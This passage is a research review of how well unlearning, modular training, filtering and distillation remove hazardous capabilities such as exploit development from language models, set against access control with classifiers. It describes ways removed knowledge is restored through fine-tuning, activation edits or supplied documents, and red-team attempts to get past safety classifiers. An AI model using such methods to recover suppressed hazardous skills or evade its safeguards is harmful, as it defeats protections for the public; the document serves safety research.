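Unlearning after training can also be superficial in mixture-of-experts models. *GRIP* (2026) reports that existing methods redirect the router away from the experts that have the knowledge, rather than erasing it.

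### Finer divisions

*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) avoids subject labels by automatically sorting the training data into clusters. A small router chooses which block of parameters receives the main update from each cluster. To make the model forget an example, the developer applies an existing unlearning method to the relevant block only. On two unlearning benchmarks, this preserved more of the model's other abilities than existing methods did, with a similar amount of forgetting. But the method still depends on post-hoc unlearning, and the paper doesn't propose deleting a whole block. Other blocks might rely on it, since every prediction uses the whole network.

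In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divided the data much more finely, so that each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles could be removed. Each layer of their billion-parameter model had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. Every article used the shared neurons and its own random selection of 100 from the pool. Those 100 neurons receive fewer conflicting updates from other articles, so facts unique to the article tend to be stored there. Facts that recur in many articles are stored in the shared neurons.

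The researchers tested removal by replacing an article's selection of neurons with that of the most similar article. The model lost most facts that appeared only in the removed article but kept those that also appeared in other articles, much like a model retrained without the article. The model also matched an ordinary transformer on four general benchmarks. The researchers also removed the Harry Potter books as a single source, and the model relearned them no faster than one that had never trained on them.

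This method is poorly suited to a composite capability because it is designed to preserve what the model learns from many sources. Removing a collection of exploits might erase details found only there, but it would leave the programming and planning skills that the model learned from other documents. The developer also has to define the removable sources before training.

Permanent deletion is also difficult, because each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles. Two articles share only about one neuron on average, so deleting one article's neurons does little harm to another. But deleting the neurons for 80 unrelated articles would eliminate about 63% of the pool. The alternative is to keep the neurons and never activate an unwanted article's selection again, but the information then stays in the weights, available to anyone who has them.

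### Entanglement and later training

Roland and colleagues caution that if a target capability overlaps substantially with abilities the model should keep, clean separation may be impossible with any method, including theirs.

There is also little evidence about how well modules would work in a finished product. As of July 2026, Anthropic had not used GRAM in its production models. The experiments stopped after pretraining, but commercial models are then trained further on instructions and feedback. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this later training would strengthen or weaken the separation. If the modules were on during later training, the core could learn some of the restricted material from relevant examples. If they were off, the model might not learn to use them well. Ghosal and colleagues don't know either, but suggest that adding a penalty during later training might help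 preserve the separation.

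## Whether a removed capability can be rebuilt from what remains

Later training can accidentally undo a removal, sometimes even when the training data are unrelated to the removed subject, as *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) points out. Anyone who has a model's weights can also try to undo it on purpose. How easily they succeed depends partly on whether the developer removed the capability or only suppressed it.

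Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. If a method really removes that fact, the weights would come out the same, apart from random variation, in a world where the right answer was 1949. In symbols:

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

Here *Y* is the right answer, θ is the trained weights, *U* is the unlearning method, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the weights still depend on the answer but the model no longer gives it, the method has only suppressed the fact.

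Nobody can calculate whether a removed capability can be rebuilt from what remains in a large model. Researchers instead use relearning tests, in which they briefly train the model on the removed subject and measure how much of the capability returns.

### What a relearning test compares

If researchers retrain a model on the same facts they later test, a good score may only show that the model learned them again. Deeb and Roger therefore made models unlearn a set of largely unrelated facts, retrained the models on four fifths of the set, and tested them on the rest. Knowing when one event happened hardly helps to date another, so correct answers about the remaining facts must come mostly from information still in the weights.

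They tested three methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Each test used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. They then calculated:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5%. More aggressive unlearning didn't help much. In one test, RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained questions to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

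The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% recovery would mean a score of about 53%. That is 79% of the original's margin over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still have been recovered.

Facts that a model learned in fine-tuning were sometimes easier to remove. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then tried to remove them with three unlearning methods. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the methods but still high for RMU. Studies that teach a model facts about invented authors and then remove those facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

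This kind of test doesn't work for a skill such as coding, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. Practice on some programs helps with others, so it's hard to divide the data into independent parts. The best alternative is to compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the skill. If the unlearned model learns it much faster, something must have survived. When Shilov and colleagues made this comparison for biology, the RMU model needed only about a seventh as much text to learn the subject as the filtered models did.

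Models that never learned a subject can be very slow to pick it up. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, whereas several hundred steps or fewer consistently undo earlier safeguards. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed medical text from the training data and found that the resulting models were ten times more robust to fine-tuning than models treated with a leading unlearning method. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. With the best filter, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute.

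### How RMU can hide a capability

RMU stands for representation misdirection for unlearning. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which also introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU fine-tunes the model to minimize a sum of two terms:

forget term = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ‖*h*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖², over tokens *t* in the forget set

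retain term = α Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*)‖², over tokens *t* in the retain set

Here *h*(*t*) is the activation at a chosen layer, *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is its value in the original model, and *u* is a random direction. The constant *c* sets how far training pushes activations on hazardous text along *u*, and α sets how strongly it keeps activations on ordinary text at their original values. Training therefore turns the activations on hazardous text into something close to noise and leaves the others nearly unchanged.

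An early version of the method pushed activations toward those of a novice instead of in a random direction. It lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, close to chance, and its accuracy on general knowledge questions only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Simple classifiers trained on the activations did little better than chance at recovering the answers. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the method didn't merely hide the knowledge. But the weights may still hold knowledge that isn't present in the activations, and such classifiers would miss it.

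Training can satisfy the forget term by scrambling the activations at one layer, without erasing what the weights contain. Li and colleagues found that updating three adjacent layers was enough. The other layers keep whatever they contributed to the capability, although the later ones now receive scrambled input. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment that supports this explanation. Without changing the weights, removing certain directions from an unlearned model's activations raised its accuracy on hazardous biology to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

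Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why retraining works so quickly. Activations on the forget set vary much more along a few dominant directions than along the rest. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant ones, which many texts share, so retraining on some texts reverses the change for others. Their simplified analysis gives:

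share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*k*σ²*T*)

Here σ² is the variance along a direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps, and *k* is a constant. If *k*σ² is 0.1 for a dominant direction and 0.001 for a minor one, 30 steps reverse 95% of the change along the first and 3% along the second.

### Whether newer methods do better

Xiao and colleagues used this idea to keep unlearning out of the dominant directions, then ran Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B. Their method, MCU, removes those directions from the loss, whereas an earlier method, CIR, removes them from the weight updates. MLP Breaking is an alternative to RMU that makes MLP outputs on the forget set perpendicular to the original outputs.

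| Method | Hazardous cybersecurity | After retraining | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The best combination stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, a big improvement on RMU. But MCU did very little on its own, so dominant directions can't be the full explanation. The retain tests also didn't include programming.

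Two other methods did well on smaller tests. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics and retrained the model on two of them. Accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps of retraining and 15% after 1,000. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), retraining on 60 samples brought accuracy on hazardous biology to 63% when the model had been unlearned with a standard method, but only to 36% when the researchers had added their own training to that method.

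These results are encouraging, but a stronger attack might reverse them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods against full fine-tuning on hazardous biology, and none prevented relearning once the researchers tried enough learning rates. That study predates Xiao and colleagues' method, MCU, so it doesn't show whether MCU would prevent relearning under the same attack.

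*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a weaker standard than relearning. It classifies RMU as erasure because prompts alone don't bring the knowledge back, though it acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. This may be a reasonable standard for a model that users can only prompt, although Deeb and Roger cite hand-crafted prompts that did extract knowledge from RMU models. The standard is much too weak for a model that anyone can download and train.

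### Copying the behavior into a fresh network

A model can behave almost exactly as if it had never learned something and still relearn it quickly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages almost perfectly matched those of the English-only model. When they trained both models on Korean, the fine-tuned model improved much faster.

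A third network, trained from random starting weights to produce the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three models behaved alike before the test, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something left in its weights.

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate an old one's outputs. The student learns only from the probabilities that the old network assigns to each token. Any remaining ability in Korean that no longer affects those probabilities is therefore not something the student is trained to develop. A developer could unlearn a capability with little compute and then distill the result into a fresh network. Lee and colleagues tried this with RMU and two other unlearning methods. With all three, the students relearned more slowly than the unlearned models, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered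 data.

Full distillation means training a new model, which is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

A larger α destroys more of what remains of the capability, but the repair then takes more compute, while β sets the scale of the noise. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. It worked less well on hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B. Relearning became slower, but MMLU scores fell by about 5% on average, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

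Distillation gives less protection against rebuilding when the removed capability is composite. To match its teacher at ordinary programming, a student has to learn to read code, debug and plan. Distillation could discard any remaining mechanisms used only for exploit development, but the student would relearn everything exploit development shares with ordinary programming.

Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment comes closest to testing whether a removed capability can be rebuilt from what remains. They removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, and distillation again slowed relearning. But the numbers in the multiplication problems were no higher than 20, so a network could have memorized the answers without using addition.

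### Putting the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model can use information in its prompt without relearning it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, models trained on filtered data did well, much like models trained on unfiltered data.

Models with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that redirects activations on harmful text, did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. The two defenses therefore complement each other. But fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, even when the training text was ordinary Wikipedia text, and no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied abstracts.

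The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows that filtered models can find and use a stated fact, but not that they can follow a technical document through a long task. The second ability matters more for exploit development and depends on general skills that filtering is supposed to preserve.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. A composite skill combines general skills from a huge number of documents with specialist facts that may come from only a few, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group.

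### The reassembly argument

These results suggest a general argument against removing composite capabilities:

1. A composite capability consists of general skills and a smaller part of its own, such as specialist knowledge.
2. A removal that spares the general skills takes away only the smaller part.
3. Someone can supply that part again through training examples or documents, or the model can work it out by reasoning.
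4. A model that has all the parts can perform the whole task.

If all four premises are true, a developer can't remove exploit development for good while leaving programming intact.

The first premise is plausible for exploit development but could be false for other capabilities. The second premise follows from the first, since the retain set is meant to preserve the general skills.

Some evidence supports each route in the third premise. Marosi and Antal's chess models needed very little extra training to learn to respond to check. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that models can often reconstruct an unlearned fact by reasoning from related ones, and proposes removing those supporting facts as well. For a composite skill, however, much of the support comes from abilities the developer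 wants to keep.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Li and colleagues note that a model with hazardous knowledge may still lack the reasoning to combine it into the steps of building a weapon. Small language models have also failed to chain skills they had separately, but a few dozen examples usually fixed this, so difficulty combining knowledge may not be much of a barrier for a capable model.

The argument also complicates relearning tests. A model that programs well but never learned to write exploits might pick up the skill quickly. An unlearned model could relearn the skill no faster than this baseline, which would count as complete removal, and still regain it with little training. The developer needs to know how much training relearning takes, as well as how that compares with the baseline.

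The main reply to the reassembly argument is that missing specialist knowledge still makes a capability harder to rebuild. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the computing took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, but good data may be much harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting suitable training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. They add that when an attack relies on a search tool, the model probably adds little, because a person could search without it.

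That last point is much more convincing for facts than for skills. Someone who finds a document about a class of software flaws still has to exploit one, and a model with strong general skills might do that for them. As those skills improve, models will probably need less outside help to make up for what was removed.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can make reassembly harder by restricting fine-tuning and screening users' prompts. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that such screening is necessary even after perfect unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could also make use of reassembly, by leaving dual-use knowledge out of the model and giving only trusted users access to a database that contains it. None of these measures would constrain someone who had downloaded the weights.

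## Exploit development as a test case

Even if the reassembly argument is right, some parts of exploit development may be easier to remove than others. An imperfect removal could still be useful if it did little harm to programmers and people who defend software. Most removal experiments in this area have targeted knowledge about cyberattacks. The best measurements of the practical skill of developing exploits come from AI developers and government evaluators, who weren't trying to remove it.

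### Removing knowledge about cyberattacks

Since 2024, many unlearning papers have used the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues published together with RMU. These papers usually treat 25%, the score expected from guessing, as the ideal result.

Some of the questions are harmless, though. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, checked a sample of 128 and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. One asks which command changes a file's permissions. Their main model, Gemma 2 9B, answered 58% of the benchmark correctly before unlearning. Suppose it had to guess on the dangerous questions but still got 58% of the harmless ones right:

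expected score = (108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 30%

If a model answered all the harmless questions correctly, its expected score would be 37%. A model whose score has fallen to 25% has therefore probably lost some ordinary computing knowledge too.

Easley and Farquhar's method, LIRA, changes how a model represents a question rather than how it answers. A classifier learns to distinguish questions about cyberattacks from other questions, using activations from two thirds of the way through the network. Training then adjusts the model's middle layers to minimize:

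λ<sub>1</sub> × (classifier's probability that a hazardous question is hazardous) + λ<sub>2</sub> × (change in the model's outputs on ordinary questions)

The classifier and the model take turns training, so the classifier can pick up any differences that remain.

LIRA lowered Gemma's accuracy from 58% to 37% and Llama 3.1 8B's by 22 percentage points. The loss on ordinary computing questions hardly changed in either model. RMU lowered Gemma's accuracy slightly more, by 24 points, but the model's answers then often contained nonsense. A simpler method, which raised the loss on hazardous answers and lowered it on ordinary ones, cut accuracy by only 1 point and made the model much worse at ordinary computing questions.

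These are good results on a fairly demanding retain test. But LIRA may work by preventing the later layers from recognizing the question, in which case the knowledge could still be in the weights. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that the model may still have the knowledge but be unable to express it, and that the method won't stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced UNCD-Cyber, a benchmark that scores forgetting and retention separately. It has about 34,000 questions on cyberattack techniques and 2,000 on ordinary computer science, such as data structures. They tried eight unlearning methods on two models, and the table shows four of the methods on Llama-3-8B. Gradient ascent trains a model to get worse at predicting the forget text, and NPO is a variant designed to do less general damage.

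| Method | Cyberattack knowledge | Computer science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.0% | 57.2% | 62.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 13.9% | 16.0% | 28.6% |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 16.8% | 30.2% | 59.8% |
| NPO with retain training | 50.1% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| RMU | 58.7% | 56.6% | 61.1% |

The third row shows why the choice of retain test matters so much. Gradient ascent with retain training lowered the model's computer science score by 27 points but its general knowledge score by only about 2, so it looks very selective if only general knowledge is tested. NPO with retain training largely spared computer science but removed only 12 points of cyberattack knowledge, about a third of the original model's margin over guessing. RMU removed only 3 points.

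Across all the methods and both models, accuracy on cyberattacks and accuracy on computer science correlated at 0.97. The correlation with general knowledge was 0.96, so much of the first correlation probably reflects models that unlearning had broken, rather than entanglement. Scores far below 25% also suggest that some models had stopped giving usable answers.

An average can also hide knowledge that remains in a model. Lang and colleagues estimated each model's knowledge of 13 areas of cyberattack, and found that unlearning affected some areas more than others. After NPO with retain training, for example, Llama's knowledge of reconnaissance was largely unaffected. They then generated extra forget data for areas where knowledge had survived, which removed more of the targeted knowledge but slightly weakened other abilities.

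Neither WMDP nor UNCD-Cyber tests whether a model can write an exploit. UNCD-Cyber's harder questions describe scenarios that combine several techniques, but answering a question about such a scenario is much easier than carrying it out. The models in these experiments also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and almost certainly couldn't develop serious exploits. The experiments therefore measure how well one kind of knowledge can be separated from another.

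Experiments on code itself haven't filled this gap. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) reports that existing methods can make a model forget particular code but often leave the model much less useful. Shan and colleagues largely avoided that damage, but they also targeted particular programs rather than a skill.

### Where the skill comes from

Tests of practical skill in exploit development give a model a real program and automatically check whether its exploit works. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 now-fixed flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It divides the work into 16 capabilities on five levels, from reaching the flawed code to taking complete control of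 the process that runs it.

All the tested models could reach or trigger the flaws, but only those since Claude Opus 4.6 got much further. Claude Mythos Preview achieved complete control for 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model did so for any of them in the standard setup. On ExploitGym, a broader benchmark, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The research group Epoch AI compared about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

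Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview's exploit skill came from general improvements rather than explicit training. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) similarly attributes any security skill in that model to "general improvements in capability rather than targeted training". It compares Opus 5 with the earlier Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest model for security work, all run without their usual safeguards.

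| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

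The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is good evidence that exploit skill can rise sharply without security-focused training. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic withheld such training from both models. But both learned from a huge amount of public text, which presumably included plenty about software flaws. So a model may still need specialist knowledge, even if it doesn't need a separate stage of training to acquire it.

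However, Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, even though Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as the new state of the art on coding and knowledge-work tests. This suggests that exploit development is not simply programming ability applied to a different problem, since we would then expect two models this close at programming to be closer at exploits. Mythos 5 may have extra components for exploit development, or it may have had training that Opus 5 lacked.

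The gap could also arise because a complete exploit requires many steps in a row to succeed. If a Firefox exploit took ten equally difficult steps, Opus 5's success rate of 52.4% would correspond to 93.7% per step, and Mythos 5's rate of 88.4% to 98.8% per step. A difference of 5 points in general reliability would then be enough to produce the gap, without any private components. The commentator thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 started out close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour limit, which fits a difference in how well the models handle long tasks.

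The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that the best models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks two years before Mythos Preview, which could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. AISI later tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and judged it similar to both Mythos models, in findings that Anthropic reproduces. That version completed one simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts. The simulated networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so the tests probably depend more on planning and persistence than on developing difficult exploits. AISI found a smaller difference between the models than the results above, but the two are compatible if Mythos 5's advantage is mainly in the hardest part of the work.

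Anthropic has also tried to limit the skill. ITPro quotes the company as saying that while training Opus 4.7 it experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce these capabilities". Thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes the resulting model as more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar at security tasks. This is the most direct sign that a developer can improve a model's programming without improving its exploit development equally. It is hard to know how much the intervention contributed unless Opus 4.7 is compared with a version trained without it. The intervention may also have taught the model to use the skill less rather than removing it, which would be easier to undo.

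None of these results locates exploit development inside a model. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, and neither LIRA nor the methods tested on UNCD-Cyber identify the components that write exploits. Anthropic monitors the activations of Opus 5 with a probe, a simple classifier that flags possible cyberattacks. If the probe works, the activations contain information about the kind of request, but the components that provide this information may not be the ones that write exploits. Locating the skill would take an ablation test on a model that can develop real exploits.

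### Which parts could go

**Reading code and reasoning about program state** are almost certainly shared with ordinary programming, since nobody can change a program safely without them. Code and logic tasks also share many of their top neurons. Removing these abilities would stop most exploits, but it would ruin the model for programmers, and defenders could no longer use it to check whether a fix works.

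**Debugging** is probably shared as well. The lowest level of ExploitBench requires a model to reach or trigger a known flaw, which programmers also do to confirm a bug before they fix it. Every tested model could do this, even those that made no progress toward an exploit. Removing this ability would deprive defenders of something they use constantly, and it would not affect the step that distinguishes the most dangerous models.

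**Planning a long task** isn't specific to security. The attack scenarios in Anthropic's tests require a model to recover from errors, avoid dead ends and keep track of earlier steps. Any agent that spends hours on a large software project needs the same abilities. Damaging them might greatly reduce the number of complete exploits, since small losses in reliability add up over many steps, but it would also make other long projects fail more often for the same reason.

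**Finding flaws** is more of a security skill, but defenders need it at least as much as attackers do. Anthropic calls it a core part of developing secure software and allows all users of Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 nearly tied at this task, which suggests that strong general programming ability is enough to do it well. There may therefore be little to remove that is used only for finding flaws.

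Finding flaws in binaries could be easier to separate. A binary is a program in the form a computer runs, without its source code. Reading one is a somewhat different skill from reading source code, and it may have components of its own, as individual programming languages seem to. Anthropic blocks this use for most people because attackers often lack the source code. Removing the skill would still hurt defenders who need to examine software they didn't write. Thezvi also points out that Anthropic's rule favors companies that share only binaries.

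**Specialist security knowledge** is the part of exploit development most likely to be private, at least in its details. The results with LIRA suggest that a model can stop expressing much of this knowledge while its general computing knowledge stays nearly the same. Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module also supports this, though it was trained on academic papers and tested only on text prediction. But defenders need to know how attacks work to recognize and prevent them, so removing this knowledge could hinder their work even if the model's other capabilities were unaffected.

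Removing the knowledge may also become less effective as models improve. In one ExploitBench task, Mythos Preview produced a far more reliable exploit than the publicly known ones. Cheng and colleagues report that one of the benchmark's creators had considered the same plan with another expert and dismissed it as too complex, and that there was no public information on the technique. Filtering out every document about known exploits wouldn't necessarily have prevented this exploit, because the model seems to have worked out the plan itself.

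The ability to turn a flaw into a working exploit is the most attractive target for removal. Models differ greatly in this ability even when they are about equally good at finding flaws, and most programmers never need it. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, says that the company classes exploit development as high-risk dual use and finding flaws as ordinary dual use. Removing the ability would still hinder some defenders. Security testers write exploits to find out whether an attacker could get into a system, and a working exploit can show that a flaw is serious enough to fix first.

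It's much less clear that exploit development has separate components to remove. Mythos 5's advantage could come from such components or just from greater reliability at each step, and current evidence fits both.

### Removal or access control

Since June 2026, Anthropic has restricted these skills mainly through access control. It released one model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). When a classifier flags a security request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier covers offensive work in general, including exploit development, reconnaissance and moving through a network (The Hacker News, 2026).

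This gives the public roughly what removal is supposed to achieve, a model that programs very well but is much weaker at developing exploits. The skill still exists in the model, which is an important advantage because verified defenders who need it can apply for exemptions. The company can also change what it allows without retraining the model, as it did when it let users of Opus 5 search source code for flaws.

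The classifiers also have trouble separating attacks from ordinary work. Thezvi reports that the safety classifiers' trigger rate on FrontierBench fell from 42% with Fable 5 to 5% with Opus 5. A 42% rate would be a serious nuisance for programmers. But a false alarm affects only one request, while a badly targeted removal makes the model worse at every request that depends on the damaged components.

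The safeguards also seem fairly hard to get around. In tests of an early version of Opus 5, one outside team spent about 100 hours and completed one of the attack tasks, using prompts specific to that task. Another team spent about 16 hours without success, and an automated attacker failed despite making 150 attempts per task. A determined group could spend far longer, and Anthropic doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfect.

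Roland and colleagues argue that restricting a capability itself gives stronger assurance against misuse than classifiers or training a model to refuse. An attacker whose prompt fools a classifier gets the full skill, but no prompt can restore a module that the company has deleted. Their proposal is a form of access control, since approved users could still have the module. It would protect against misuse while preserving legitimate use if exploit development fit into a module, but nobody has demonstrated this for a skill so entangled with programming.

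Critics can argue that removal largely harms legitimate users. Easley and Farquhar, who favor better unlearning methods, say that removing dangerous security knowledge is "likely a nonstarter" if it makes a model substantially worse at all computing tasks. A developer that accepted such harm would also be at a disadvantage against competitors that didn't.

For a model that stays on a company's servers, access control currently seems the better tool. The company can see its drawbacks and adjust them, and defenders can still use the skill. Trying to reduce the skill during training could still be worthwhile as a second layer, so that a successful jailbreak gives access to a weaker model.

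Classifiers can't protect published weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without a classifier. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. A developer who wants to publish such a model has to weaken its ability to develop exploits beforehand or accept that attackers will have that ability. Even partial removal could help if it made complete exploits much less reliable and took substantial expertise to reverse. The developer would need to test whether the model could still produce working exploits after determined fine-tuning, and whether it could still fix bugs in the same kinds of programs, rather than rely on a low WMDP score alone.
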